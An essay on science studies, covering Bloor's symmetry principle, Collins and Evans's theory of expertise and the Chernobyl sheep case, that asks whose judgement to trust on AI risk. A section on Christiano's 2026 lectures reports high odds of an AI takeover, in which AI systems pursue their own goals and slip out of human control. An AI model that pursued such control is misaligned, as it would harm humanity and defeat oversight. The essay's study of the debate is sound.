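# The Third Wave of Science Studies and Who Counts as an Expert on AI Risk

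## The symmetry principle and the dispute over who can speak about AI risk

Science studies is the academic field that examines how scientists work, how they settle disputes and how the rest of society uses their conclusions. One of its founding rules is the symmetry principle of David Bloor, a philosopher and sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, which requires anyone explaining why people hold a belief to use the same types of cause whether the belief is true or false. The rule is useful for explaining scientific disputes, but much less useful to someone who has to act before a dispute is settled. In 2002 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans therefore proposed a "third wave" of science studies that would again distinguish experts from non-experts. AI risk here means the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophe, including human loss of control or extinction. The dispute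 over it is unsettled, and the several groups that claim authority on it give greatly differing estimates of the risk.

### Explaining true beliefs and false ones

The sociologists of scientific knowledge, who started work in the early 1970s and mostly in Britain, wanted to explain the content of scientific knowledge, which their discipline had left alone. *Here and Everywhere* (Shapin, 1995) describes an older view that limited sociologists to explaining scientific errors, the growth of scientific institutions and perhaps why researchers crowded into one topic and neglected another. On that view, evidence, logic and method already explained why scientists accepted good theories. Even Robert Merton, who founded the sociology of science, did not study the content of scientific knowledge.

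*Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007) records Bloor's account of how Edinburgh's Science Studies Unit, where he worked, began. The biologist C. H. Waddington thought that science students needed courses on science and society, and the university hired three people aged about twenty-four to create them: Bloor, the sociologist Barry Barnes and the historian Steven Shapin. Barnes had been a research chemist, Shapin had worked in genetics, and Bloor had studied mathematics and experimental psychology. Their background matters because critics later took them for enemies of science, while they saw themselves as studying science the way scientists study everything else, by looking for causes.

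Bloor set out the approach in 1976 as a list of postulates under the name "Strong Programme". Lynch (2017), in *STS, symmetry and post-truth*, distinguishes two of them that readers often confuse. Impartiality requires explaining true beliefs as well as false ones, rational as well as irrational ones, and successes as well as failures. Symmetry requires explaining true and false beliefs by the "same types of cause". For example, a historian might say that some astronomers accepted the right theory because of the evidence and others rejected it because of their religion. This satisfies impartiality because it explains both beliefs, but it breaks symmetry because only the false belief gets a social explanation.

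The "same types of cause" can include causes that are not social. Bloor's first postulate, which the course slides *The ‘strong programme’ and scientific anti-realism* reproduce, calls for causal explanation and allows that other types of cause will "cooperate" with the social ones. Explanations can cite eyesight and apparatus, as long as they do so for both true and false beliefs.

### The circularity argument

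In *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, Collins (2018) argues for such a rule roughly as follows.

1. An analyst asks why scientists came to believe X and not Y.
2. The obvious answer is "because X is true".
3. But the analyst has no private access to the truth about X. An analyst who calls X "actually true" is reporting a belief, usually one learned from the same scientists.
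4. Put that meaning back into the answer, and it becomes: scientists and the rest of us believe X and not Y because we believe X and not Y.

An older article, *What's wrong with relativism?* (Collins, 1998), has the best example. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light, and failed to detect it. Decades later Dayton Miller repeated the measurement with what physicists considered the most sensitive instrument yet built, found a drift of 11 kilometres per second, and won a prize for it from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Physicists now know that special relativity is right and that Miller must have made a mistake. But that knowledge was an outcome of the argument, so it cannot be part of the reason most physicists sided with Michelson and Morley. Nobody choosing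 between the two results at the time knew it in the way physicists do now. If they had, Miller would have thrown out his own data and the Association would not have given him the prize.

Collins's remedy is to assume, for the purpose of the analysis, that the truth of the matter has no influence on what scientists believe about it, and then to look for what did persuade them. In a dispute over gravitational-wave detectors that Collins followed, the journal *Physical Review* rejected the original finding, published a criticism of it after another journal had accepted the finding, and then rejected the rebuttal. An analyst who is already sure the finding was wrong has little reason to notice how the journal treated the two sides.

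A critic should challenge step 3. "True" does not ordinarily mean "believed". Someone who calls X true expresses a belief, but the claim is about the world, and the world may well have helped cause that belief through the instruments. The philosopher Larry Laudan, whom Collins names as an opponent, held that the truth of true beliefs explains why people accept them. That view seems hard to fault for old and settled questions, and Collins concedes a good deal here. In *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism*, Collins (2014) imagines an analyst who waits thirty or forty years, until only a crank would doubt the result, and then explains its acceptance by its truth. Collins's only objection is that one would not learn much that way.

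So the argument seems to have its full force only while a dispute is unresolved, when an analyst who announces the winner is just taking a side. Collins's later paper comes close to this view, calling the attitude vital for "truth in the making", whatever one thinks about truth afterwards. Disputes about whether AI will escape human control are still unresolved, so analysts can't yet interpret them in light of the outcome.

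### Relativism as a method and as a doctrine

Defenders of the symmetry principle have been called relativists, but the word has two different meanings. Relativism as a doctrine is the claim that whether a proposition is true depends on who interprets it. Collins defends relativism as a method, which restricts what analysts may put into their explanations and involves no claim about truth.

Collins illustrates the difference with the Catholic Mass. Many people in Northern Ireland believe that the bread and wine only represent the body and blood of Christ, while many in the South believe that they become the body and blood. A sociologist explains both beliefs by upbringing, but that explanation doesn't show what happens to the bread. Collins does not believe in transubstantiation, attributes his disbelief largely to upbringing too, and points out that the Southerners could still be right.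 A social explanation of a belief is no evidence against it, and the same holds when somebody explains a view about AI by the people its holder associates with.

In the interview with Briatte, Bloor says that the symmetry principle calls for "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs. Critics have often read it as the thesis that all beliefs are equally valid, which Bloor calls a fantasy of theirs. The principle's wording distinguishes true beliefs from false ones, and someone who thought all beliefs equally valid would have little reason to do that. Lynch similarly reads symmetry as a procedural maxim that lets analysts keep their convictions about who is right, provided they keep them out of the explanation. Lynch leaves open whether anyone can do this.

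Method and doctrine are not entirely separate, though. Bloor does hold a mild doctrine, which he readily calls relativism, that no knowledge is absolute and all of it is open to revision. Bloor also thinks that Collins takes the method too far, because an analyst who acts as though the natural world had no effect on beliefs about it leaves out one of the causes of those beliefs. They do disagree about this, but neither will explain the winners' belief by the fact that the winners were right.

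### Two statements about AI

On 9 November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano opened that year's Hinton Lectures, three public evenings in Toronto hosted by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He explained that in a takeover, AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge on Earth, as humans are today, and a person who wanted to stop them would be about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). If development goes on as fast as possible, he said, the chance of a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". He put the chance for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about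 10%*).

Five months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) had reported dates that seem less alarming. They came from a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Respondents forecast when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

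The two statements do not quite contradict each other, though they sound as if they do. The Institute asked about ability (strictly, about the year in which most of its own panellists will agree that AI has the ability), while Christiano was talking about control. AI systems might take control while still doing some office jobs worse than a good professional, or they might outdo every professional without anybody losing control of them. Christiano also distinguishes the two. In an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave a one in three chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government exists within a year if nobody slows down, well above the 10% for an actual takeover.

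The disagreement remains even when the questions are more alike. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the experts' estimate of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. A takeover might not count as a catastrophe under that survey's definition, and Christiano's even odds of a takeover assume development at full speed. Still, the two figures differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

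### Whom to believe

Most of the discussion of AI risk comes from four groups. Machine learning researchers design and train AI systems. AI safety researchers study how such systems could act against human intentions or escape human control, and how to prevent this. Social scientists study how people and institutions build, use and govern AI, and how it affects them. Forecasters estimate the probability of outcomes that can be checked by a set date, and track how accurate their estimates are.

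Many people belong to more than one of these groups. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, according to Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. But Christiano also helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a machine learning method that trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and Christiano's estimate of a coin flip within three years is a forecast. The "experts" on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Deciding to trust the experts therefore does not settle which side to trust.

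Hardly anyone can check the arguments for themselves instead. Checking Christiano's requires knowing how training shapes a model's goals, how much faster AI research goes once AI does it, and what the newest models have been doing inside the companies that build them. Checking the panel's median requires knowing the reasoning of a large number of people, some of whom presumably reached the same year by different routes. Scientists face the same problem. Collins argues that they know nearly all the science they know from hearsay, and that even within their specialism they depend on colleagues, instruments and earlier results that they have not tested themselves. Shapin agrees, without alarm, that people hold scientific knowledge "massively on trust", and he considers that knowledge secure.

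Trust of this kind is easy when the specialists agree, but when they disagree, people have to choose which of them to trust. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran into this problem in the 1980s, when respected analysts of the cold war differed so deeply about how it was going that one had to wonder what "expert" meant.

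One response is to believe nobody. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Harford treats such figures as more or less made up. They may be, but a listener who rejects them will still act as if the risk had some size, most likely a small one, and that is also a judgement about AI. The disagreement is also not a sign that the parties are incompetent, since Collins found deep and lasting disagreement among very capable scientists in the best of the hard sciences.

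Another response is to wait, as a historian would. Physicists took about half a century to settle the experiments on the constancy of the speed of light. Christiano's three years end in November 2029. Meanwhile, a sociologist could write a symmetrical study of the dispute, tracing Christiano's alarm and the panel's later dates to the same kinds of cause: training, colleagues, employers and the evidence each side saw. A legislator voting on AI next spring could learn a lot from the study but would still have to decide whose judgement to rely on.

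## The third-wave case that expertise is real and can be sorted

Collins and Evans wrote *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) for people in the legislator's position. They describe a dilemma in which a government can refer technical decisions to the widest democratic process and risk paralysis, or follow the best expert advice and risk public opposition. Sociologists had by then made it much harder to defend expert advice in the old way, by saying that scientists have special access to the truth. Collins and Evans looked to specialists' skill and experience for another reason to value expert advice.

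### Three waves and two problems

Collins and Evans divide the history of science studies into three waves, and apologise for the caricature. Researchers in the first wave, in the 1950s and 1960s, did not question the basis of science. At that time, a good scientific training let a person speak with authority in one field and often in others. The second wave began in the early 1970s, includes the work of Bloor and Collins, and still continues. Its researchers showed that experiments, observations and theories are not enough to end a scientific dispute, and that scientists also draw on things usually considered outside science.

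Second-wave work helped with what Collins and Evans call the Problem of Legitimacy, which is that citizens resist technical decisions that certified scientists make alone and behind closed doors. After the second wave, it was hard to argue that citizens were wrong to resist, since people without certification often know relevant things. But nobody had said how far participation in technical decisions should extend beyond certified experts, which is the Problem of Extension.

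One referee of the 2002 paper doubted that the Problem of Extension existed, because showing that people negotiate the boundaries of expertise doesn't imply that everyone should have a say. Collins and Evans replied that without some criterion of expertise nobody can be excluded, and that many readers had drawn this conclusion. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), Collins recalls analysts who used the idea of "lay expertise" to justify vaccine scares, as though folk wisdom were equal to scientific understanding. Still, Collins and Evans concede in the 2002 paper that the usual fault in practical politics is the opposite one, that experts judge in secret. They present the Problem of Extension as an academic problem that might become a practical one.

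Their third wave keeps the findings of the second and adds a normative theory of expertise, which covers who should count as an expert as well as who is treated as one.

### Picking experts before the dispute is over

Other referees objected that if "expert" is a label people win or lose during a dispute, one can identify the experts "only after the dust has settled". Collins and Evans call this the expert's regress, after Collins's earlier idea of the experimenter's regress. Scientists cannot tell whether a failed replication refutes a finding unless they know that the replicator did the work competently. Much of that competence is tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot spell out, so scientists can argue indefinitely about whether the replicator was competent.

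The paper's reply is that politics moves faster than scientific agreement. Ministers and judges therefore choose experts before the science is settled, whatever sociologists say about it. Collins and Evans think people who study knowledge for a living should help them choose.

This shows that somebody has to identify experts early, but not that anybody can. To argue that it is possible, the paper draws on its authors' own research experience. A sociologist who studies a science understands very little of it at first, works hard to follow the specialists' conversation, and sometimes fails. Collins failed completely with the theory of amorphous semiconductors, but in research on paranormal metal-bending he learned enough to publish a contribution in *Nature*. If expertise were only a label that others attach, there would have been nothing to learn.

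The regress is also a much weaker objection if being an expert is distinguished from being right. Dayton Miller was wrong about the ether, but even before the argument was over, physicists could see that he knew how to measure. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2019), a later chapter that reuses the old title, recommends aiming for the "best" decision instead of the "right" one. It can take half a century or more to learn which decision was right, but people can identify the best experts in the short term and take their advice. The best decision in this sense may still turn out badly, and when the best experts disagree, the recommendation doesn't settle which ones to follow.

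### Where the line between experts and others runs

Collins and Evans draw a scientific dispute as a target. The bull's-eye is the core-set, the specialists whose experiments or theories bear directly on the dispute, perhaps a dozen people or half a dozen groups. The next ring holds all other scientists, and the outer ring holds the public. In an esoteric dispute, such as the one over gravitational waves, only the core-set can legitimately settle the science.

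Collins found that scientists at the centre of a dispute are less certain than those further away, a pattern he called "distance lends enchantment". Members of the core-set keep hearing one another's objections, so their doubts shrink slowly and never quite vanish. Other scientists learn of the dispute through simplified accounts in journals, from colleagues and in the press. Often they also have to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to fund cold fusion, which leaves no room for small doubts. Outsiders therefore add the last bit of certainty, and textbook writers pass it on to students. Collins told Physics Today that from far off the work may look either decisively perfect or decisively wrong. The pattern is only a tendency, and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie pointed out that doubt can grow again when a science enters policy-making.

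Problems arise when the public sees a science before its core-set agrees. People who have only seen settled science expect definite answers. When they see specialists quarrelling and changing their minds in response to ordinary-looking arguments, they may well decide that their own opinion is as good as anyone's.

Members of the core-set hold no more degrees than the scientists in the next ring, but they have worked on the problem for years among others who work on it. If that experience is what qualifies them, a scientist from another field lacks the qualification and counts as an ordinary citizen on a public question outside their speciality. By the same reasoning, a person with the relevant experience but no degree belongs among the experts. Collins and Evans therefore redraw the diagram with the boundary around specialists, certified or not, where the first wave had drawn it around certified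 scientists.

Collins and Evans call uncertified specialists "experience-based experts" and drop the term "lay expertise", because a lay person is by definition not an expert. Collins had been less strict about the term before. He and Trevor Pinch wrote a chapter about sheep farmers, *The science of the lambs*, in a book that also has a chapter on "AIDS cures and lay expertise".

Collins and Evans seem too harsh on scientists from neighbouring fields. A statistician who reads a report of a drug trial can surely see things in it that most citizens can't. Collins and Evans say that scientists' beliefs about distant sciences are nearly always mythology, which may be true, but they do leave some room for experience that carries over from one field to another.

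### Kinds of expertise

Their classification starts with a sociologist visiting a laboratory. On the first day the visitor has "no expertise", which means too little even to study the field sociologically. With time the visitor may acquire interactional expertise, which is enough fluency in the specialists' language to make sound technical judgements, but not the ability to do the practical work. Visiting sociologists seldom reach contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the field's work and add to it.

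These categories leave out the managers of big scientific projects. The leaders of a gravitational-wave project that Collins studied had come from high-energy physics and could not have done most of the work they supervised. Yet it would be absurd to rank them with the visiting sociologist, because they knew from their own careers what contributing to a science involves. Collins and Evans call this referred expertise, by analogy with referred pain, such as leg pain caused by a back injury. It has limits. Some of the project's scientists thought that high-energy physics was too different from gravitational-wave research and had given the managers a misleading picture of the skills required. In later work, Collins relies more on interactional expertise to explain how such managers do their jobs, and Gary Sanders, who managed the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, agreed that it had been central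 to his role.

Two further abilities, translation and discrimination, matter when groups of experts deal with each other or with the public. Translation is putting one group's knowledge into terms that another group can use. It takes interactional expertise in both fields and some of the skill of a journalist or playwright, which is notoriously hard to explain. Discrimination is judging a claim by social knowledge of who makes it and how. It involves asking whether the speaker belongs to the right networks, has relevant experience, and has made unreliable claims before. It also involves asking whether the claim is consistent and whether it is suspiciously convenient for the speaker.

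Nearly everyone has some ability to judge experts, which Collins and Evans call discrimination. The chemist Martin Fleischmann, co-founder of cold fusion, knew far more about the subject than the newspaper readers who dismissed it. In Collins and Evans's account, the readers relied on a social fact, that mainstream scientists had looked at cold fusion and given it up. Outsiders can judge this way only after mainstream scientists have reached a conclusion. While a dispute is open, outsiders must rely on signs of integrity, track record and self-interest. Collins considers the public's ability to judge experts unreliable unless people have local knowledge.

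### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

The case Collins and Evans use most began with the Chernobyl nuclear accident in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. In early May, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto the British hills, and on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of North Wales and parts of Cumbria in north-west England. A ban in Scotland followed four days later. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, estimates that more than four million sheep were affected, about a fifth of all those in Britain.

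The ban was supposed to last three weeks. The caesium in a lamb halves about every twelve days, so meat at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram, the level in early Cumbrian samples, should have dropped below the official limit of 1,000 after about a week on clean grass. But the grass stayed contaminated. Government scientists had relied on research on lowland clay, which binds caesium. The fells have acid peat, where caesium stays mobile and returns through the grass to the sheep. In July the ban became indefinite.

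The sociologist Brian Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), interviewed farmers about what followed. Officials advised them to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. The farmers knew there was little of this grass, and one said the flock would reduce it to "a desert in days". Scientists also tried bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, by spreading it at different concentrations on fenced plots and testing the sheep that grazed there. The farmers warned that sheep used to the open fells would lose condition behind fences and spoil the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

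Collins and Evans conclude that the farmers had contributory expertise, in some respects more than the ministry's scientists. This is surely correct about sheep and grazing. The farmers had learned a demanding craft by apprenticeship, and their knowledge was relevant to the experiment's design. But Collins and Evans also credit them with long experience of sheep exposed to radioactive waste, because the Sellafield nuclear plant had stood nearby since soon after the Second World War. Wynne's evidence doesn't support that, since hardly anyone had measured caesium on the high fells before 1986 and farmers cannot see it. Ecologists, rather than the farmers, might have caught the mistake about peat, and some of them told Wynne that they had warned the government that the contamination would last.

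Living near Sellafield had given the farmers discrimination, the ability to judge a claim by what they knew of the people making it. They remembered the secrecy after a reactor fire there in 1957, and many disbelieved the assurance that the caesium came from Chernobyl. The scientists' evidence was the ratio of two caesium isotopes, which was roughly two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and ten to one in Sellafield's older material. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers' distrust had thus led them to a partly correct conclusion without any measurements.

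From this case Collins and Evans derive rules for combining what two groups know:

1. For two groups to combine their contributory expertise, only one of them needs interactional expertise in the other's field.
2. Only the group that has this interactional expertise can take responsibility for combining the two.
3. Someone with enough interactional expertise to ensure that the combination is done with integrity should represent the group that lacks it.
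4. A translator needs interactional expertise in both fields, though this alone does not make a translator.

So the farmers did not have to learn radiochemistry. It would have been enough for the scientists to learn from the farmers, or for a go-between, such as a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself, to put the farmers' case in terms the scientists would find hard to dismiss. But Thesis 2 makes nobody responsible for acquiring interactional expertise when neither group has it, and in Cumbria the scientists seemed unwilling to acquire or use it. Collins and Evans clearly believe the scientists ought to have learned, but that duty needs a separate thesis.

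Something like the recommended arrangement developed later. According to Nisbet, farmers came to trust scientists from a nearby research institute who lived in the area, spoke plainly and admitted uncertainty. The farmers also helped the monitoring teams and discussed the readings with them. The last restrictions nevertheless stayed in force until June 2012, 26 years after the accident. Listening to the farmers in 1986 would have prevented some bad advice and a wasted experiment, but it would not have removed the caesium from the peat.

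### Rights without expertise

The farmers also had a separate claim because they owned the sheep. To distinguish this claim from the one based on expertise, Collins and Evans imagine that just before the accident a group of London financiers buys the Cumbrian farms as a weekend resort and keeps the farmers on as managers. The financiers would gain many of the rights of ownership, but the farmers would keep all their knowledge of sheep, so they, not the financiers, would still belong in the core-set.

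The same separation applies to every public decision on a technical matter, which has a technical phase, open to people because of their expertise, and a political phase, open to citizens and stakeholders by right. These are phases in the materials-science sense, so they can coexist and neither has to come first. An opinion poll, a vote or a lawyer can represent stakeholders. Experts have to take part in person, because they must respond to whatever comes up in the work and nobody can exercise a skill by proxy. Scientists take part in the technical phase as specialists and in the political phase as citizens.

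The thought experiment proves that a person can have rights without expertise, or expertise without rights. In real cases the same people often have both, and it is harder to separate what they know from what they want. Collins and Evans accept this, and give the example of a proposed quarry. Local people know best how it would damage the area, which is a reason to oppose it. Homeowners worried about property prices will also oppose it out of financial interest, but residents who need the wages may favour it despite what they know. Since these residents' interest conflicts with their knowledge, the two can hardly be the same thing.

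### One case for more participation and two for less

Collins and Evans are suspicious of theories that always recommend more public participation, because such theories look politically motivated. They consider it a strength of their own theory that it sometimes recommends less.

Collins and Evans recommend more in the case of San Francisco's AIDS activists. The wider American movement they belonged to was not hostile to science as such. *Impure Science* (Epstein 1996) describes how members of the Boston chapter of the protest group ACT UP stood outside Harvard Medical School in 1988 and handed students a mock course outline on the conduct of drug trials. They objected to "what Harvard calls 'good science'" and wanted research that would do more for patients. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein 1995) reports that within a few years activists were full voting members of the National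 Institutes of Health committees that oversee AIDS drug development. Collins and Evans attribute this success to interactional expertise. The activists had relevant experience from the start but got a hearing only after they learned the language of the science, and translators might have got them one sooner.

Epstein's own explanation is broader. The activists learned the language and culture of medical science, but they also established themselves as political representatives, tied their arguments about method to arguments about ethics, and took sides in researchers' existing disputes about how to run trials. At some points they also needed conventional political pressure. The case is therefore good evidence that outsiders can become competent in a technical field, but weaker evidence that competence gained them access. Epstein also found that engaging with the experts' culture considerably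 changed the activists.

The two cases for less participation date from 1984. On 17 July, in Leicestershire, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the type it used to transport spent nuclear fuel. Spectators and television viewers saw the flask survive. The board's chairman, Walter Marshall, said of the public, "If they're not convinced by this they won't be convinced by anything." On 1 December, in California, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration crashed a remotely controlled Boeing 720 with 75 dummies on board. The plane carried a kerosene designed to reduce the fires that kill people in otherwise survivable crashes. It burned, and the newspapers declared the fuel a failure.

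Specialists saw other things in both films. The board had removed the flask wagon's wheels, which could have dug into the ground and worsened the impact, and there were no rails beyond the point of collision that could have pierced the flask. In California, a steel pylon had entered an engine, making the crash more severe than planned. The fire was much less severe than it looked, some passengers could have escaped, and unburned fuel had helped to cool the flames at first. When Collins showed the train film to university audiences and asked for criticisms, they never noticed the missing wheels and rails.

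These examples show that intelligent people can watch a test and misread it. They are weaker evidence for less participation, because the public had not really participated. The board had staged a show and told viewers what to conclude, and by Collins and Evans's own account many viewers were discerning enough to find Marshall unconvincing. The narrower group that Collins and Evans have in mind is also not an official one. The critics of the train test worked for Greenpeace, and those who defended the fuel worked for ICI, its manufacturer. Both had an interest in the outcome, and both qualified because they could interpret the test.

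### Expertise as membership of a group

In the 2002 paper, expertise depends on experience, but experience isn't enough. Someone who has spent years lying in bed in the morning isn't an expert at it, since anyone could do it straight away. In his 2018 article, Collins defines an expert more generally as someone who has become socialised into a specialist community. He reasons that most of what experts know is tacit and that people acquire tacit knowledge by spending time with those who have it. Wearing brown shoes is not an expertise, because it takes no socialisation. Speaking one's native language is an expertise, even where nearly everyone has it; speaking English, for example, is valued as a skill in France but not in England.

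This definition completes the answer to the expert's regress. Two gravitational-wave physicists can disagree fiercely and both be experts, and an observer can establish their expertise without knowing which of them is right. The definition also fits the Cumbrian farmers, who had passed their craft down the generations by word of mouth. It is harder to apply to a field too new to have a settled community to join.

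Under this definition, the fact that someone is an expert is no longer a reason to believe what they say. Astrologers are experts in astrology, and economists who forecast inflation with statistical models are experts in doing so, however fiercely others dispute the value of the forecasts. A government that wants advice must therefore first decide which communities to consult, and the 2002 paper, by its own account, offers almost no help with that choice beyond a reference to the scientific way of life.

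### A preference for science

Collins and Evans favour a society in which people with experience of an esoteric speciality are the best judges of what is true within it. They write that "this is the kind of society we like", but do not claim to have proved that it is the right one. They call it a form of life, meaning a shared way of acting and judging, and say that the whole paper depends on the reader's willingness to take part in it.

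The sociologist Steven Yearley, who refereed the paper, asked whether Collins and Evans would restrict judgement in the same way for Tracey Emin's unmade bed, which the Tate Gallery had exhibited as art. Most people feel entitled to an opinion on the bed. Collins and Evans answered that artists make works for people to experience, which gives an audience some authority over them, while science is less obviously made for an audience. That seems fair for gravitational waves but less convincing for lamb or aircraft fuel, which have consumers. Collins and Evans agree that their preference for restricting judgement does not carry over unchanged from esoteric science to matters that affect the public.

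Collins and Evans also had to reconcile this preference with the second wave's findings. Shapin had shown that in nineteenth-century Edinburgh, scientists' observations of the brain matched their positions in local politics. Collins and Evans accept this finding, but deny that the scientists should therefore have consulted Edinburgh's politicians about the structure of the brain. Research on the courts might also show that judges are prejudiced, but nobody would take that as a reason for judges to be more prejudiced.

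The claim that expertise is real does not depend on the preference. Someone with no respect for physics can still observe that Collins never learned to follow the semiconductor theorists, or that the farmers foresaw what fences would do to the sheep. The further claim that such people should have a special say does depend on it, and a reader who rejects the preference will find little in the paper to change their mind. Collins and Evans do point out a consequence of rejecting it. Academics who hold that science is political through and through cannot complain that tobacco companies falsified the implications of research on smoking, and can only say that the companies are on the other side.

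In practice few people seem willing to accept that consequence. Greenpeace attacked the train test on engineering grounds, the farmers criticised the bentonite trial for what it would do to the sheep, and the AIDS activists asked for better research. All of them appealed to facts that a specialist could check, so the argument applies to the people who most need to be persuaded. But they could all prefer science and still disagree about whose experience was relevant and how much it should count. A minister who prefers science to every alternative still has to decide how to weigh a radiochemist against a shepherd when each knows something the other doesn't. Collins and Evans write that the proper balance between the kinds of expertise "has still to be worked out".

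## Whether the third wave abandons symmetry

Commentators on the draft of the 2002 paper thought that a normative theory of expertise was incompatible with much of what Collins and Evans had argued before. Whether they were right depends on what the symmetry principle forbids, and sociologists disagree about that.

### Two questions about consensus

Collins and Evans reply that the second and third waves address different questions. The second wave is about how scientists come to agree, and an analyst needs some relativism about the outcome to avoid a circular answer. The third wave is about how people should decide when scientists have not agreed yet, so there is no outcome for the answer to assume. It risks a different circularity, because describing how courts and ministries give science a say does not explain why science deserves one. Relativism alone does not solve that problem, and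 Collins and Evans propose expertise as the missing element. They say they want to "hammer a piton into the ice wall of relativism" without shattering the wall.

Collins and Evans call explaining scientific disputes "downstream" work and intervening in them "upstream" work. One person can do both, but not in the same piece of work, because "symmetry is central to downstream analysis" and rules out open prescription there. Collins had already done upstream work once, when he took part in the controversy over artificial intelligence instead of chronicling it.

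Collins and Evans also point out that the second wave always treated some abilities as real. A sociologist who attributes a failed replication to a tacit skill that did not pass from one laboratory to another assumes that the skill exists. This seems the best part of their defence, because it means that a symmetrical explanation can include real abilities. In their 2002 paper, for example, they argue that the Cumbrian farmers failed to get a hearing because they lacked interactional expertise, and that the AIDS activists succeeded because they had acquired it. Whether or not this explanation is correct, it uses the same type of cause for success and failure, as Bloor required. In 2019 Collins and Evans still described their theory as consistent with the sociology of scientific knowledge.

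### What the critics fear losing

Second-wave sociologists got their results by not taking anyone's competence for granted. Collins and Evans called it self-evident that only the relevant physicists should judge a dispute in physics. Yearley, who refereed their paper, told them that sociologists had gained much of their leverage by denying this, and suggested that restricting judgement in this way required realist assumptions. Collins and Evans conceded that they needed an assumption untypical of the second wave, and said that upstream work was impossible without one.

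The circularity argument makes the worry sharper when it is applied to "competent" instead of "true". Suppose an analyst says that most physicists sided with Michelson and Morley against Miller because Michelson and Morley were the better experimenters. The analyst very likely judges them better because their result is the one in the textbooks. An explanation based on expertise could therefore still depend on what the winners established as true. Collins and Evans avoid this, since by their criteria Miller was an expert too. But people ordinarily use "expert" to mean someone who is likely to be right, and anyone who slips back into that usage is again reasoning in a circle.

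Other critics are suspicious of the sociologists' motives. The historian William Lynch (2021), in *Behind the Screens*, mentions a cynical reading on which experts on expertise are making a power play, trying to reach policymakers and judges by changing the subject from what the science says to what sociologists say about it. (Sheila Jasanoff and Brian Wynne have a separate complaint, about who frames the question, which could stand whatever happens to symmetry.)

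William Lynch (2022), in *Does Post-truth Expand or Restrict Political Choice?*, also criticises Collins from the opposite side, for keeping too much symmetry. He argues that if analysts may not assess scientists' reasons, outsiders have no grounds for challenging a scientific consensus, and the experts are always right. He would rather give up symmetry and let analysts criticise ideology in science. His description of Collins is too strong, since Collins and Evans did challenge the official experts on Cumbria. But they did so by pointing to other experts, which they could not do where all the experts agree.

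### A rule for explaining or a rule for judging

Michael Lynch, the sociologist who separated symmetry from impartiality, thinks the symmetry principle concerns a style of explanation and is narrower than both its supporters and its critics suppose. An analyst who says that a dispute could have ended differently is not claiming that it did or should have. On this reading, Collins and Evans cannot break the principle by advising a minister, because it has no bearing on advice. This is very probably the right reading of Bloor, but it also means that the principle is of no use to the minister.

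Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, would take the symmetry principle much further. *Symmetry in World-Historic Perspective* (Fuller 2022) describes the ideal behind it as "anyone could be the judge of anyone else". In an earlier reply to William Lynch, Fuller calls this position "anti-expertise" and gives several reasons for it. Everyone belongs to several groups at once, which makes it hard to say which group has jurisdiction over what. The people whom the scientific establishment excludes are better educated than ever. Defeated views also sometimes return. Max Planck vilified Ernst Mach, but Mach's critical history of mechanics inspired Einstein and Heisenberg. Fuller would let any view set the terms for judging the others, but at some point it has to prove itself against competitors or lose that privilege. To get readers used to the idea, Fuller offers a translation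 table of terms that different people use for the same thing, such as "expert consensus" and "groupthink".

Fuller applies symmetry to a dispute about AI. In June 2022 Google put the engineer Blake Lemoine on leave after he declared that its language model LaMDA was sentient, and experts accused him of anthropomorphism. Fuller thinks that a symmetrical treatment needs a criterion of sentience that ignores how a being came to have it, so that the lack of a nervous system would not count against LaMDA. But the two sides disagree partly about whether sentience requires a nervous system, and adopting Fuller's criterion settles that question in Lemoine's favour before anyone has examined LaMDA. Someone can use symmetry to explain why each side believes what it does without taking a side, but using it to judge the dispute requires choosing a criterion, and there may not be a neutral one.

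### The 2017 exchange on post-truth politics

In 2016 Britain voted to leave the European Union, the United States elected Donald Trump, and Oxford Dictionaries made "post-truth" its word of the year. It defined the word as relating to circumstances in which objective facts influence public opinion less than emotion and personal belief do. That December Fuller claimed that the post-truth condition was the symmetry principle made universal. Fuller's *What are You Playing At?* (2017) added that science and technology studies (STS), the wider field that includes science studies, had regarded science as a game from the start.

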